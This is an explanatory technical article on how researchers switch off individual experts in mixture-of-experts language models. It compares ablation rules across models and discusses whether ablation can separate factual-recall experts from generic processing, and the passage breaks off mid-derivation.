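# Ablating Individual Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models to Find Which Ones Matter for Factual Recall

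## Experts, routing and what an ablation measures

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens so far. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, some layers hold many small networks side by side, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. This allows a model to have more parameters without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion on any one token (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mixtral of Experts*, 2024). OLMoE-1B-7B, a fully open model that many of the experiments on this subject use, has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion per token (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024).

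Because the experts are separate parts, researchers can switch one off and see how the model does without it, which is called ablation. One aim is to find the experts that matter for factual recall, which means producing a fact, such as the capital of France, that is in the model's parameters but not in the prompt. Other experts may do generic processing, handling the grammar, formatting and stable attention that most text needs whatever its subject. Whether ablation can tell the two apart depends on what its numbers mean, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

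### How an MoE layer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads that vector, computes an update and adds it back. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with *N* experts, each a small feed-forward network itself, and a router that selects among them.

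The router is a learned matrix. Multiplying it by the current vector *h* gives one score $z_i$ per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest $p_i$ and runs only those. It multiplies each one's output $E_i(h)$ by a routing weight $g_i$ and adds the results to the residual stream. With *T* for the set of selected experts (and leaving out a normalization step), the output is

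$$o = h + \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and selects eight; Mixtral has eight in each of 32 layers and selects two. Models also differ in how they set $g_i$. OLMoE uses $p_i$, so the eight weights sum to less than one, while Alibaba's Qwen3 rescales the selected weights to sum to one. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in five models. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token.

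Suppose, as an invented example, that there are four experts, *k* = 2, the residual stream is *h* = (1, 1), and the weights are set as in OLMoE.

| Expert | Router score | Softmax probability | Expert's output | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | (2, 0) | (1.29, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.95) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | not computed | none |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | not computed | none |

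The layer adds the two contributions to *h* and passes on (2.29, 1.95). Expert 2 has a much lower weight than expert 1 but a larger output, so its contribution is not much smaller. If the two weights were rescaled to sum to 1, they would be 0.73 and 0.27.

### Loss, entropy and the effect of an ablation

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss at a position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next in the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

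Perplexity is *e* raised to the mean loss over a text. Cheng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 10.89 for the intact, instruction-tuned OLMoE on WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles. This equals a mean loss of 2.39 nats, about the uncertainty of choosing among eleven equally likely tokens.

Entropy, also measured in nats, is $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$ over the whole vocabulary. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability and, unlike loss, doesn't depend on which token actually comes next. A model that gives 98% to "Paris" and 2% to "Lyon" has an entropy of only 0.10 nats, but if the next token is "Lyon", the loss is 3.9 nats. A confident model can therefore have a high loss, which matters when using loss to sort tokens into hard and easy ones.

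The effect of an expert follows directly from the loss. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, define it for expert *e* at token position *t* as

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_e^{(t)} = \mathcal{L}_t^{(-e)} - \mathcal{L}_t$$

which is the loss with the expert ablated minus the loss with it intact. To see it at work, let the two numbers in the invented example be the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon", the only two words in the vocabulary, and let the text go on with "Paris". The intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.58, a loss of 0.54. Take out expert 1 and the probability falls to 0.28, the loss rises to 1.28 and the effect is +0.74. Take out expert 2 and the probability *rises* to 0.78, for an effect of −0.29. Expert 3 never ran, so its effect is zero.

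A positive value means that the expert's contribution was raising the probability of the token that came next. An effect of +0.74 nats means that the ablation divided that probability by about 2.1. A negative value means that the expert's contribution was lowering that probability, which does not make it a bad expert, because the sign depends on the text as well as on the network. If the text had continued with "Lyon", the same ablation of expert 2 would have had an effect of +0.65 nats.

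An effect of zero is the hardest to interpret. The expert may not have run, or it may have run and added almost nothing. It may have contributed a lot, but other experts or later layers compensated for its loss. Or the ablation may have shifted probability among the wrong tokens without changing the probability of the right one. An average near zero over many tokens can also hide large effects of opposite sign. Engmann and colleagues therefore also record the gap norm, the length of the difference between the layer's output with and without the expert. It measures changes in the residual stream even when they don't affect the prediction.

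Ablation here means disabling an expert temporarily. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *virtual ablation* for masking an expert during a forward pass (one run of the model over a text) while leaving the model's weights unchanged. An experimenter can do this for one expert at one position and restore it before the next measurement. Pruning removes the expert for every token, usually to save memory, and engineers often fine-tune the model afterwards to recover lost performance.

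Pruning and virtual ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same expert. A pruned expert is also missing at every earlier position, and attention passes the effects on to later ones. In "The capital of France is", the loss on "Paris" could rise because of errors at "France", even if the expert does nothing useful at the last position. Fine-tuning after pruning then changes the other experts, so the final model is no longer a clean comparison with the original. Virtual ablation has its own complication, since the experimenter must choose whether to leave the expert's slot empty (as in the example above), give it to the next-ranked expert, or rescale the remaining weights.

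### Why routing records are not enough

Ablating experts one at a time is slow, since a full test of OLMoE covers 1,024 of them. Counting which experts the router selects takes very little compute, and the first studies of what experts do relied mostly on such counts.

Jiang and colleagues counted how often Mixtral selected each expert on different parts of The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, at the first, a middle and the last layer. The distributions were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, although the researchers had expected that some experts might specialize in subjects such as mathematics or biology. Only a synthetic mathematics set differed slightly. The regularities they found were closer to syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did indentation. Neighbouring tokens also shared experts more often than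 chance would predict. In Wikipedia text at the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 23.6% of the time, against 12.5% for random assignment.

*OpenMoE* (2024), which studied a family of models trained from scratch, found almost no specialization by domain and a great deal by token. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended. "Can", "will" and "would" shared an expert, as did "have", "has" and "had". The paper calls this context-independent specialization. Perhaps its most useful example is expert 21, which looked like a domain expert because it received an outsized share of code and mathematics. The tokens most often routed to it offer a simpler explanation, since they included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both.

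Muennighoff and colleagues reached a different conclusion for OLMoE. The router included one first-layer expert in its eight selections for nearly 100% of tokens from arXiv papers, compared with 12.5% under uniform routing, and an expert in layer 7 received mostly geographical words. The same measurement on Mixtral showed nearly uniform routing. Both *OLMoE* and *OpenMoE* speculate that Mixtral's experts began as copies of a single dense network and stayed alike.

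Differences between layers explain part of the disagreement. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that the router is a linear map, so similar vectors must get similar experts, and that vectors take in more context as they pass through the layers. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the word "apple" had largely the same first-layer experts in an everyday sentence and a coding one, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that token identity was dominant in the first layers and context was important in the middle ones. It suggests that *OpenMoE* missed this because it did not break its results down by layer, but *OpenMoE* reported comparing layers and finding no significant differences. That fits better with the explanation Wang and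 colleagues prefer, that the OpenMoE models had not trained for long enough.

Routing patterns show which tokens reach an expert, but not what the expert does with them. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee point out that a selected expert has only had the opportunity to process a token, and its output may still be close to zero. They instead measure activity by the length of the weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i(h) \rVert$. Even this doesn't measure the expert's effect on the prediction, for the same reasons that a zero is hard to interpret.

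Muennighoff and colleagues write that an expert with a 0% share of a domain's tokens can be removed without hurting performance on that domain. This follows from the formula, at least if the other weights stay the same, because an expert outside *T* adds nothing to the sum. But the model might also be able to do without an expert that receives 100% of the arXiv tokens, since two experts could receive entirely different tokens and still be able to replace each other. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore go beyond what token counts can support when they take specialized routing as a sign of little redundancy in what the experts know.

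Engmann and colleagues describe this as inferring the effects of an intervention from observations alone, and they note that interpretability researchers have done this before. Researchers treated attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions until experiments showed that the weights did not predict the effects of perturbing the inputs.

### Three claims about an expert and a fact

Suppose an experimenter ablates an expert and finds that the loss on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" goes up. At least three different claims could be made from this result, and researchers often move from one to the next without saying so.

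The weakest claim is that the expert affects the output. The ablation establishes this almost by definition, but only for that token and that way of switching the expert off. The main doubt is whether the harm comes from losing this particular expert or from putting the network into an unfamiliar state. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) raises this problem for zero ablation in general, because a network's internal values are seldom zero. The problem is slightly smaller in MoE models than in most others, because any given expert contributes exactly nothing on most tokens. However, adding up seven experts' contributions is still unfamiliar to a model that has always used eight.

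A stronger claim is that the expert is needed for the fact. Showing this takes more than a rise in loss. The model must stop producing the answer when that expert is removed, but still produce it when other experts active at the same moment are removed instead. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, build the second condition into a measure of specificity, which subtracts the average effect of other experts active in the same layer on the same prompt from the expert's own effect. They measure these effects by restoring experts to a corrupted run instead of removing them from an intact one. The comparison with other experts matters because, in the experiments of *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), switching off the same number of experts at random also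 did appreciable harm.

The strongest claim is that the expert stores the fact, which ablation alone cannot establish. Suppose an expert only signals that the next word should be the name of a city. Without it, the model might complete "The capital of France is" with "a" or "located", and the loss on "Paris" would rise sharply. The model would need the expert for this fact and thousands of others, even though the expert held no information about France. More generally, as Hanna and colleagues point out, interventions of this kind show which parts are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. A better test of storage would be to edit the expert's parameters and see whether this one fact changes while related facts do not. Lu and colleagues state explicitly that their effects do not identify where knowledge is stored. Hu and colleagues are less careful. They take a positive ablation effect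 to imply that the expert "possesses unique knowledge" that the token requires, which is close to claiming that the expert stores the fact.

### Double dissociation

None of the three claims implies that an expert serves factual recall and not generic processing. Both the imaginary city-name expert and an expert that every sentence depends on would pass a test on capitals. Separating recall from generic processing requires a comparison across tasks, and neuropsychology has a standard form for it.

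The form is the double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual definition: damage to brain area A impairs function 1 but not function 2, and damage to area B impairs function 2 but not function 1. The textbook pair is Broca's area, where damage impairs the production of speech, and Wernicke's area, where damage impairs its comprehension. For experts, the result would look like this, with invented numbers:

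| Mean change in loss, in nats | Tokens that complete a fact | Tokens that grammar settles |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A ablated | +0.40 | +0.02 |
| Expert B ablated | +0.03 | +0.35 |

The top row alone is a single dissociation, which may arise just because factual tokens are more fragile. Suppose a model is choosing between two words and gives the correct grammatical token a probability of 99%. Shifting the gap between the two logits by one against that token raises the loss by 0.02 nats. The same shift against a factual token at 50% raises it by 0.62 nats. An ablation that caused the same shift in both cases would make the expert look specialized for knowledge, even though the difference in loss came only from the starting probabilities.

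The bottom row rules that explanation out. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof that carries over easily. If both columns depended on one underlying quantity, such as the general health of the forward pass, and reducing it never improved either loss, then the losses in the left column would imply that ablating A leaves the model in worse health than ablating B. The losses in the right column would imply the opposite, so no single such quantity can account for the table.

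A double dissociation is a strong result, but neuropsychologists have argued about its limits for decades. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to classical work in which double dissociations appear in distributed networks, including artificial ones, that have no separable modules. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* cites doubts about the reliability of inferences from both single and double dissociations. A clean double dissociation would therefore show that experts A and B contribute differently to the two kinds of token, but it would not show that either is a self-contained module or settle the question of storage.

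Artificial networks also pose a problem that neurologists rarely face, because they have so many parts to choose from. Among OLMoE's 1,024 experts, some pair will look like A and B by chance, so the experimenter has to pick the pair on one set of tokens and test it on another.

The "generic processing" in the right-hand column may also be more than one thing. Hanna and colleagues compared the parts of five language models that carry out ten tasks, five formal (getting the form of language right) and five functional (such as facts and reasoning). The formal and functional tasks shared few parts, but the formal tasks also shared few parts with each other. A second measure gave more support for a divide between formal and functional tasks, since the parts for one formal task did other formal tasks better than they did functional ones. If grammar is as scattered as the first measure suggests,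 an expert whose removal doesn't harm subject–verb agreement could still be essential for closing brackets, and a single grammar test would miss this.

Two papers come close to this design. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) impairs individual experts in OLMoE and scores the model on semantic tasks and on BLiMP, a test of syntax. Impairing the 10% of experts that mattered most for the semantic tasks cut the semantic score from 0.57 to 0.11, while the syntax score fell more slowly as the experts that mattered most for syntax were impaired. These results show a double dissociation only if each group of experts is also tested on the other group's task and impairing it does little harm there. The semantic tasks also ask how similar two sentences are, which is different from recalling a fact. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) does test factual recall. It scores all 256 of Mixtral's experts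 on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming the capitals of 20 countries, but it has no grammar test, so the comparison between facts and grammar is still missing.

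## Four ways of switching off an expert, compared on five models

Switching off an expert requires deciding whether another expert takes the empty slot and how much weight the remaining experts get. In November 2026 Cheng and colleagues compared four combinations of these choices on identical sets of disabled experts. In one model, perplexity was 15,000 times as high under one combination as under another, although the same experts were disabled and the router selected from the remaining experts in the same way.

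### The four rules

As before, $p_i$ is the softmax probability of expert *i*, *T* is the set of *k* experts that the router selects, and $g_i$ is the weight of selected expert *i* in the intact model. *D* is the set of disabled experts, and *T′* is the set of the *k* highest-scoring experts outside *D*. The intact weights sum to $m_T$, and those of the disabled experts in *T* sum to $m_D$.

| Rule | Experts that run | Weight of expert *i* | Sum of the weights |
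|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | survivors of *T* | $g_i$ | $m_T - m_D$ |
| Renormalization | survivors of *T* | $g_i / (m_T - m_D)$ | 1 |
| Removal with re-routing | *T′* | recomputed by the model's own rule | $\sum_{i \in T'} q_i$, or 1 if the model normalizes |
| Unnormalized re-routing | *T′* | $p_i$ | $\sum_{i \in T'} p_i$ |

Freezing is the simplest. The router selects as usual and the layer leaves out the disabled experts' contributions, so the output changes by exactly the sum of those contributions. Renormalization keeps the same survivors but scales their weights up until they sum to one. Removal with re-routing hides the disabled experts from the router before the softmax. Other experts fill the empty slots, and since the probabilities must still sum to one, each remaining probability rises to

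$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_D}$$

where $p_D$ is the total probability of the disabled experts. Unnormalized re-routing brings in the same replacements but keeps the original probabilities as weights.

The four-expert example from the previous section shows how much the rules' results can differ. If we disable expert 1, which was raising the probability of "Paris", expert 3 runs under two of the rules. We assume its output is (3, 0).

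| Rule | Weight of expert 2 | Weight of expert 3 | Probability of "Paris" | Effect on the loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0.24 | none | 0.28 | +0.74 |
| Renormalization | 1.00 | none | 0.02 | +3.48 |
| Removal with re-routing | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.13 | +1.53 |
| Unnormalized re-routing | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 | +0.56 |

The effect of switching off one expert on one token ranges from 0.56 to 3.48 nats. Most of the harm under renormalization comes from expert 2, which was not ablated. Its output favours "Lyon", and renormalization quadruples its weight.

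### The weight rule a model trained with

Whether a rule distorts the layer depends on how the model set its weights during training. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite use the raw probabilities, while Qwen3 and IBM's Granite models normalize the weights to sum to one.

The sum matters because it sets the size of the experts' combined output relative to the residual stream, which passes through the layer unscaled. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects eight of 256 experts per layer and normalizes their probabilities. They found that the eight probabilities sum to 0.182 on average before normalization, so normalizing multiplies them by about 5.5. The rest of the network was trained with contributions of that size. Removing normalization lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice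 exam covering 57 subjects, by 27.5 percentage points.

The next block only partly corrects for this. It begins with RMSNorm, which divides the whole residual stream by its root-mean-square size and so cancels any change in the size of the entire stream. But a weight rule rescales only the experts' part, which also changes the stream's direction, and RMSNorm doesn't undo that. In *FN-Prune*, Li and Xu (2026) show algebraically that RMSNorm largely cancels the effect of removing a single contribution that points the same way as the stream, but not the effect of removing an equally long one that points in another direction.

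Cheng and colleagues use the weight sums to make a prediction for each type of model. In a raw-probability model, renormalization raises the sum from below one to exactly one, multiplying every surviving contribution by $1/(m_T - m_D)$. None of the other three rules raises the sum to one, so renormalization should do the most damage. A normalized model, however, was trained with its selected weights rescaled to sum to one. The rule that differs from the others there is unnormalized re-routing, which shrinks each surviving contribution to $s_T$ times its trained size, where $s_T$ is the sum of the originally selected raw probabilities. With the value of $s_T$ from Qwen3.6, this would cut each contribution by more than 80%.

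The argument depends only on scale, not on what the experts compute. It identifies the worst rule in each type of model but doesn't predict how large the damage will be.

### Half the experts at once

The test covered five instruction-tuned models. Cheng and colleagues ran 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text, through each model and ranked the experts in every layer by the strength of their activation. They then disabled the lowest-ranked experts in each layer, up to half of them, and left all parameters unchanged. All four rules worked with the same disabled set. These are the perplexities on WikiText-2 with half the experts disabled:

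| Model | Weights in training | Intact | Freezing | Renormalization | Removal with re-routing | Unnormalized re-routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | raw | 10.89 | 798.58 | 16,072.70 | 232.77 | 352.42 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | raw | 9.00 | 17.21 | 258,621.64 | 45.20 | 16.64 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | normalized | 7.89 | 112.63 | 73.98 | 44.26 | 10,301.60 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | normalized | 9.22 | 256.08 | 186.57 | 73.28 | 4,095.87 |
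| Qwen3-30B | normalized | 8.01 | 11.23 | 11.54 | 10.90 | 111.84 |

The prediction correctly identified the worst rule for all five models. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Under freezing, its perplexity was 17.21, equivalent to a mean loss of 2.85 nats, compared with 2.20 for the intact model. Under renormalization, which rescales the remaining experts' weights, the mean loss was 12.46 nats, worse than guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The two rules differ only in the rescaling, so the missing experts can't explain the gap.

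A second experiment shows the same thing with no experts disabled. Cheng and colleagues changed the number of experts that OLMoE runs per token from its usual eight. With 16 experts and raw weights, perplexity was 10.75, slightly better than normal. Forcing the weights to sum to one raised it to 88.76. The same change raised perplexity from 15.28 to 27,852 with four experts, and from 55.66 to 105,420 with two. The increase is larger with fewer experts because their probabilities have a smaller sum and must be multiplied by a larger factor to reach one.

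Rescaling can also hurt normalized models if the factor is large enough. When Chen and Yao cut Qwen3.6 from eight active experts to four and rescaled the four weights to sum to one, accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.65 points. When they instead divided by the summed probability of the top 16 experts, still running only four, it fell by 0.35 points. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found lower accuracy with renormalization after fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B to skip experts. In the perplexity table, renormalization was slightly worse than freezing for Qwen3 but better for both Granite models. We can therefore use the training rule to avoid the disastrous choice, but not to pick the best of the remaining ones.

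These perplexities all come from switching off multiple experts at once. Half of OLMoE's experts is 512, spread across all 16 layers, and each damaged layer passes its errors on to the next. Freezing those experts raised the mean loss by 4.3 nats. When Engmann and colleagues ablated only the highest-weighted active expert in one layer of OLMoE, the mean loss rose by 0.009 to 0.082 nats, depending on the layer.

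The damage also depends heavily on which experts are switched off. Freezing three random halves of Granite-3.1-3B's experts gave perplexities from 11,428 to 93,759, compared with 112.63 for freezing the half with the weakest activation. All three random halves did more harm when frozen than the weakest-activation half did under the supposedly worst method. In OLMoE, however, weak activation was a poor guide to which experts the model could spare. Under removal with re-routing, random halves gave perplexities of 86 to 106, less than half the 232.77 from removing the least active experts.

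With half its experts frozen, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 58.5% to 25.0% on MMLU, exactly what guessing would give. It fell only from 83.1% to 78.7% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage in the prompt, and from 71.7% to 69.1% on WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a sentence refers to. This is only a single dissociation, since no other set of experts produced the opposite pattern, so it doesn't establish that the frozen half held the model's knowledge and the other half its grasp of language. Accuracy on ARC-easy, which asks for school science facts without supplying them, fell only from 80.3% to 64.4%, so some of what the model lost on MMLU must have been something other than facts.

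Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, tested the importance of scale independently. They pruned the same experts each time, always let other experts fill the slots, and varied only the scale of the weights. With half the experts pruned, using the scale from training gave higher average accuracy on nine tasks in all four models tested, by 3.39 points in OLMoE, 4.67 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 2.08 in a Granite model and 1.68 in Moonlight, another model that normalizes.

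The two groups disagree about removal with re-routing in raw-probability models. Cheng and colleagues count it as following the training rule, because the weights are still softmax probabilities. Ali and colleagues count it as a mismatch, because hiding experts from the softmax inflates all the other probabilities. The alternative that scored better in their tests on these models is what Cheng's group call unnormalized re-routing. The perplexities mostly favour Ali's reading. With the same procedure for choosing replacements, DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a perplexity of 16.64 when the original probabilities were kept and 45.20 when they were recomputed. In OLMoE, keeping the original probabilities was also better with a quarter of the experts disabled (19.61 against 23.60), but worse with half disabled (352.42 against 232.77). The dispute hardly matters when only one expert is removed, because the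 inflation depends on how much probability is removed.

### One expert at a time

Suppose the probabilities of a layer's eight selected experts sum to 0.40, and the expert to be ablated has a probability of 0.05. Its weight is 0.05 in a raw-probability model and 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, in a normalized one. The next-ranked expert, which may take its place, has a probability of 0.03. The table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies the weights of the other seven selected experts.

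| Rule | Raw-probability layer | Normalized layer |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 1 | 1 |
| Renormalization | 1/0.35 = 2.86 | 1/0.875 = 1.14 |
| Removal with re-routing | 1/0.95 = 1.05 | 0.40/0.38 = 1.05 |
| Unnormalized re-routing | 1 | 0.40 |

If the ablated expert's output is zero on this token, freezing correctly gives it an effect of zero. In the raw-probability layer, renormalization nearly triples the other seven contributions, so the loss will probably change and the ablated expert will appear to matter. In the normalized layer, unnormalized re-routing creates a similar false effect by cutting the remaining experts' contributions to 40% of their size.

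Comparing several experts doesn't cancel the error, because the factor depends on the removed expert's weight. In the raw-probability layer, renormalizing after ablating an expert of weight 0.02 multiplies the other experts' weights by 2.63, and after ablating one of weight 0.10, by 3.33. Experts with larger routing weights would therefore tend to look more important regardless of what they computed. An experimenter testing whether routing weights predict importance could then find a correlation created by the ablation method. One control would be to apply the same factor to the other experts without removing the expert, and see how much of the effect remains.

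In a normalized layer a factor of 1.14 is modest, but it still changes what the ablation measures. Write *w* for the expert's weight, *f* for its output and *y* for the weighted sum of all the selected experts' outputs, itself included. Li and Xu show that removing the expert and renormalizing changes the residual stream by

$$\Delta r = \frac{w}{1-w}\,(y - f)$$

whereas freezing changes it by $-wf$. At a weight of 0.125, the first expression is one seventh of the difference between the layer's combined output and the expert's own. An expert with a large output identical to *y* would have no effect at all, and an expert with an output of zero would have an effect of *y*/7. Renormalization therefore measures how far an expert departs from the others on that token. An expert that pushes hard towards "Paris" alongside seven others doing the same could look dispensable. *RAZOR* (2026) gives a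 counterexample along these lines, showing that even with equal weights, the sizes of the experts' outputs don't determine which single deletion changes the layer least.

### Losing a contribution, with or without a substitute

Freezing measures the effect of removing one expert's contribution while leaving the layer's other contributions unchanged. This is the most direct comparison for testing a claim about what an expert does in the intact model, even though the layer doesn't normally run with a contribution missing.

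Re-routing measures the change in loss after another expert takes the removed one's place. If the experts ranked eighth and ninth for "The capital of France is" push towards "Paris" equally well, freezing the eighth raises the loss, but removing it lets in the ninth, and the loss hardly changes. Freezing therefore measures the expert's contribution, while re-routing measures how well the model performs without it. Re-routing is the right measure for deciding which experts to delete from a deployed model, but as a measure of contribution it misses any expert that has a good substitute.

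The substitute may also do harm of its own. If the ninth expert pushes towards "Lyon", the loss rises even when the eighth was contributing nothing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, separate the parts for the removal of expert *j* and its replacement by expert *r*:

$$y - y^{(-j)} = g_j f_j + \sum_{i \in T \setminus \{j\}} (g_i - \tilde g_i) f_i - \tilde g_r f_r$$

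Here $\tilde g$ denotes the new weights. The first term is the switched-off expert's lost contribution, which is all that freezing removes. The sum is the effect of reweighting the remaining experts, and the last term is the substitute expert's contribution.

The last two parts seem to make little difference to which experts are chosen for pruning. Liu and colleagues ranked the experts of four models by the size of the full change and again by the lost contribution alone, using about half a million tokens. The two sets of experts to prune overlapped by around 95% in most cases and by about 85% in the worst. One reason may be that the replacement experts have limited weight. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) proves that in a normalized layer they never carry more total weight than the experts they replace, since the router had scored them lower.

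That agreement is reassuring for pruning but less so for work on single facts. The rankings add up changes in a layer's output over many tokens, regardless of whether each change helped or hurt the prediction. On any one token, the substitute could still account for most of the effect on the loss.

A fifth option, used by a pruning method called MoNE, replaces the expert's output with its own average over the tokens that normally reach it. Ali and colleagues found that with half the experts pruned, this was worse than re-routing at the trained scale in OLMoE (49.1% average accuracy against 51.5%) and about equal in Moonlight. It is useful for studying a single expert because it removes only the part of the output that varies from token to token, where information about a particular fact would have to be. An expert that adds much the same vector to every token it receives would therefore show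 almost no effect. The method would not separate facts from grammar by itself, since the processing of grammar also varies from token to token.

### What happens in later layers

All four rules control only the layers in which they disable experts. Every later router receives a residual stream altered by the ablation, so it may select different experts. Freezing fixes the routing decisions only in the ablated layer.

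In *TENP*, He, Zhu and Xiong (2026) counted how often the router selected each expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite before and after expert pruning. After pruning, the router selected some of the remaining experts much more often and others less often, and it stopped selecting a few altogether. These changes were larger in deeper layers. The distance between the pruned and the full model's layer outputs also grew with depth, although it dropped sharply at the last layer. This experiment also removed many experts at once, and removing a single expert would disturb the routing much less.

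Even a small disturbance can matter for one fact, however. Suppose an expert in layer 3 marks the phrase "capital of France" as geography, and the router in layer 10 uses that mark to select the expert that supplies "Paris". Ablating the layer 3 expert raises the loss on "Paris" because the layer 10 expert never runs. The layer 3 expert is necessary for the answer even though it doesn't store the fact.

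Experimenters can handle this knock-on effect in two ways. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which swaps experts at three chosen layers, normally lets routing in the other layers change and counts the downstream consequences as part of the intervention's effect. The alternative is to record which experts the intact model selected and force the later layers to use them again. The difference between the two measurements gives only an estimate of how much of the effect came through changed routing, because forced routing may send later experts altered vectors that they would not otherwise have received. This problem does not arise for interventions in the last MoE layer, since no router comes after it.

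## Sorting tokens by model uncertainty

An experimenter has to choose both how to switch an expert off and which tokens to measure the effect on. An expert that serves factual recall should matter for tokens that complete facts and not for others, but ordinary text has no labels to tell them apart. The model's own uncertainty is easy to compute and can substitute for labels, on the theory that grammar is easy to predict and rare facts are hard. Hu and colleagues sort tokens this way in the first stage of Counterfactual Routing, their method for changing which experts a model runs.

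### The top and bottom tenth by loss

Hu and colleagues run the intact model on 1,000 tokens sampled from the validation part of C4 and record the loss on each. They call the 100 tokens with the highest loss hard and the 100 with the lowest loss easy, and leave out the other 800. They take the hard tokens to represent long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that seldom appear in training data, and the easy tokens to represent common syntax. They chose general web text over a set of factual questions to keep benchmark answers out of the analysis, so neither the text nor the sorting by loss favours factual statements.

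The paper sorts tokens by measured uncertainty, but it assumes that hard tokens reflect knowledge and easy tokens reflect syntax. It reports no check of this assumption against labelled facts.

Hu and colleagues describe their split as based on uncertainty, which fits entropy better than loss, since loss also depends on the token that actually came next. Entropy equals the average loss the model would have if the text followed the model's own probabilities. For a well-calibrated model the two therefore agree on average, but they can differ widely on a single token. The table sets the earlier example of Paris and Lyon beside two more invented ones:

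| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Next token | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | 98% Paris, 2% Lyon | Paris | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The capital of France is | 98% Paris, 2% Lyon | Lyon | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| For lunch she had | 5% for each of 20 dishes | soup | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| The painter was born in the village of | 5% for each of 20 villages | the right village | 3.00 | 3.00 |

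If the text wrongly continues with "Lyon", the token counts as hard when sorted by loss but easy when sorted by entropy. The same is true of typos. Unlike loss, entropy can be used to sort tokens while a model is writing, before anyone knows the right answer. But neither measure distinguishes the village example, where the model lacks a fact, from the lunch example, where it has a free choice, because the values are identical. Both measures also class "Paris" as easy, although producing it is a clear case of factual recall.

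### A sensitivity score for layers

The first use that Hu and colleagues make of the split is to score layers. They multiply the output of layer *l* by 1.1, leave the other layers alone, and record the average rise in loss over a set of tokens *D*, which they call $S_l(D)$. The layer's score is the ratio

$$R_l = \frac{S_l(D_{\text{hard}})}{S_l(D_{\text{easy}}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ guards against division by zero. Layers with higher scores then get to run more experts.

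The ratio is meant to correct for depth. A disturbance in an early layer passes through more later layers, each of which may amplify it, so early layers could look important for every kind of token. Suppose that scaling layer 3 raises the loss by 0.40 nats on hard tokens and 0.020 on easy ones, and scaling layer 20 raises it by 0.30 and 0.005. Layer 3 has the larger raw effects, but its ratio is 20 and layer 20's is 60.

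Hu and colleagues support the correction with a derivation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream $h_l$, which measures how strongly a small change there affects the loss, obeys

$$\lVert \nabla_{h_l} \mathcal{L} \rVert \;\le\; \beta_l \, \lVert \nabla_{h_L} \mathcal{L} \rVert, \qquad \beta_l = \prod_{k=l+1}^{L} (1 + \lambda_k)$$

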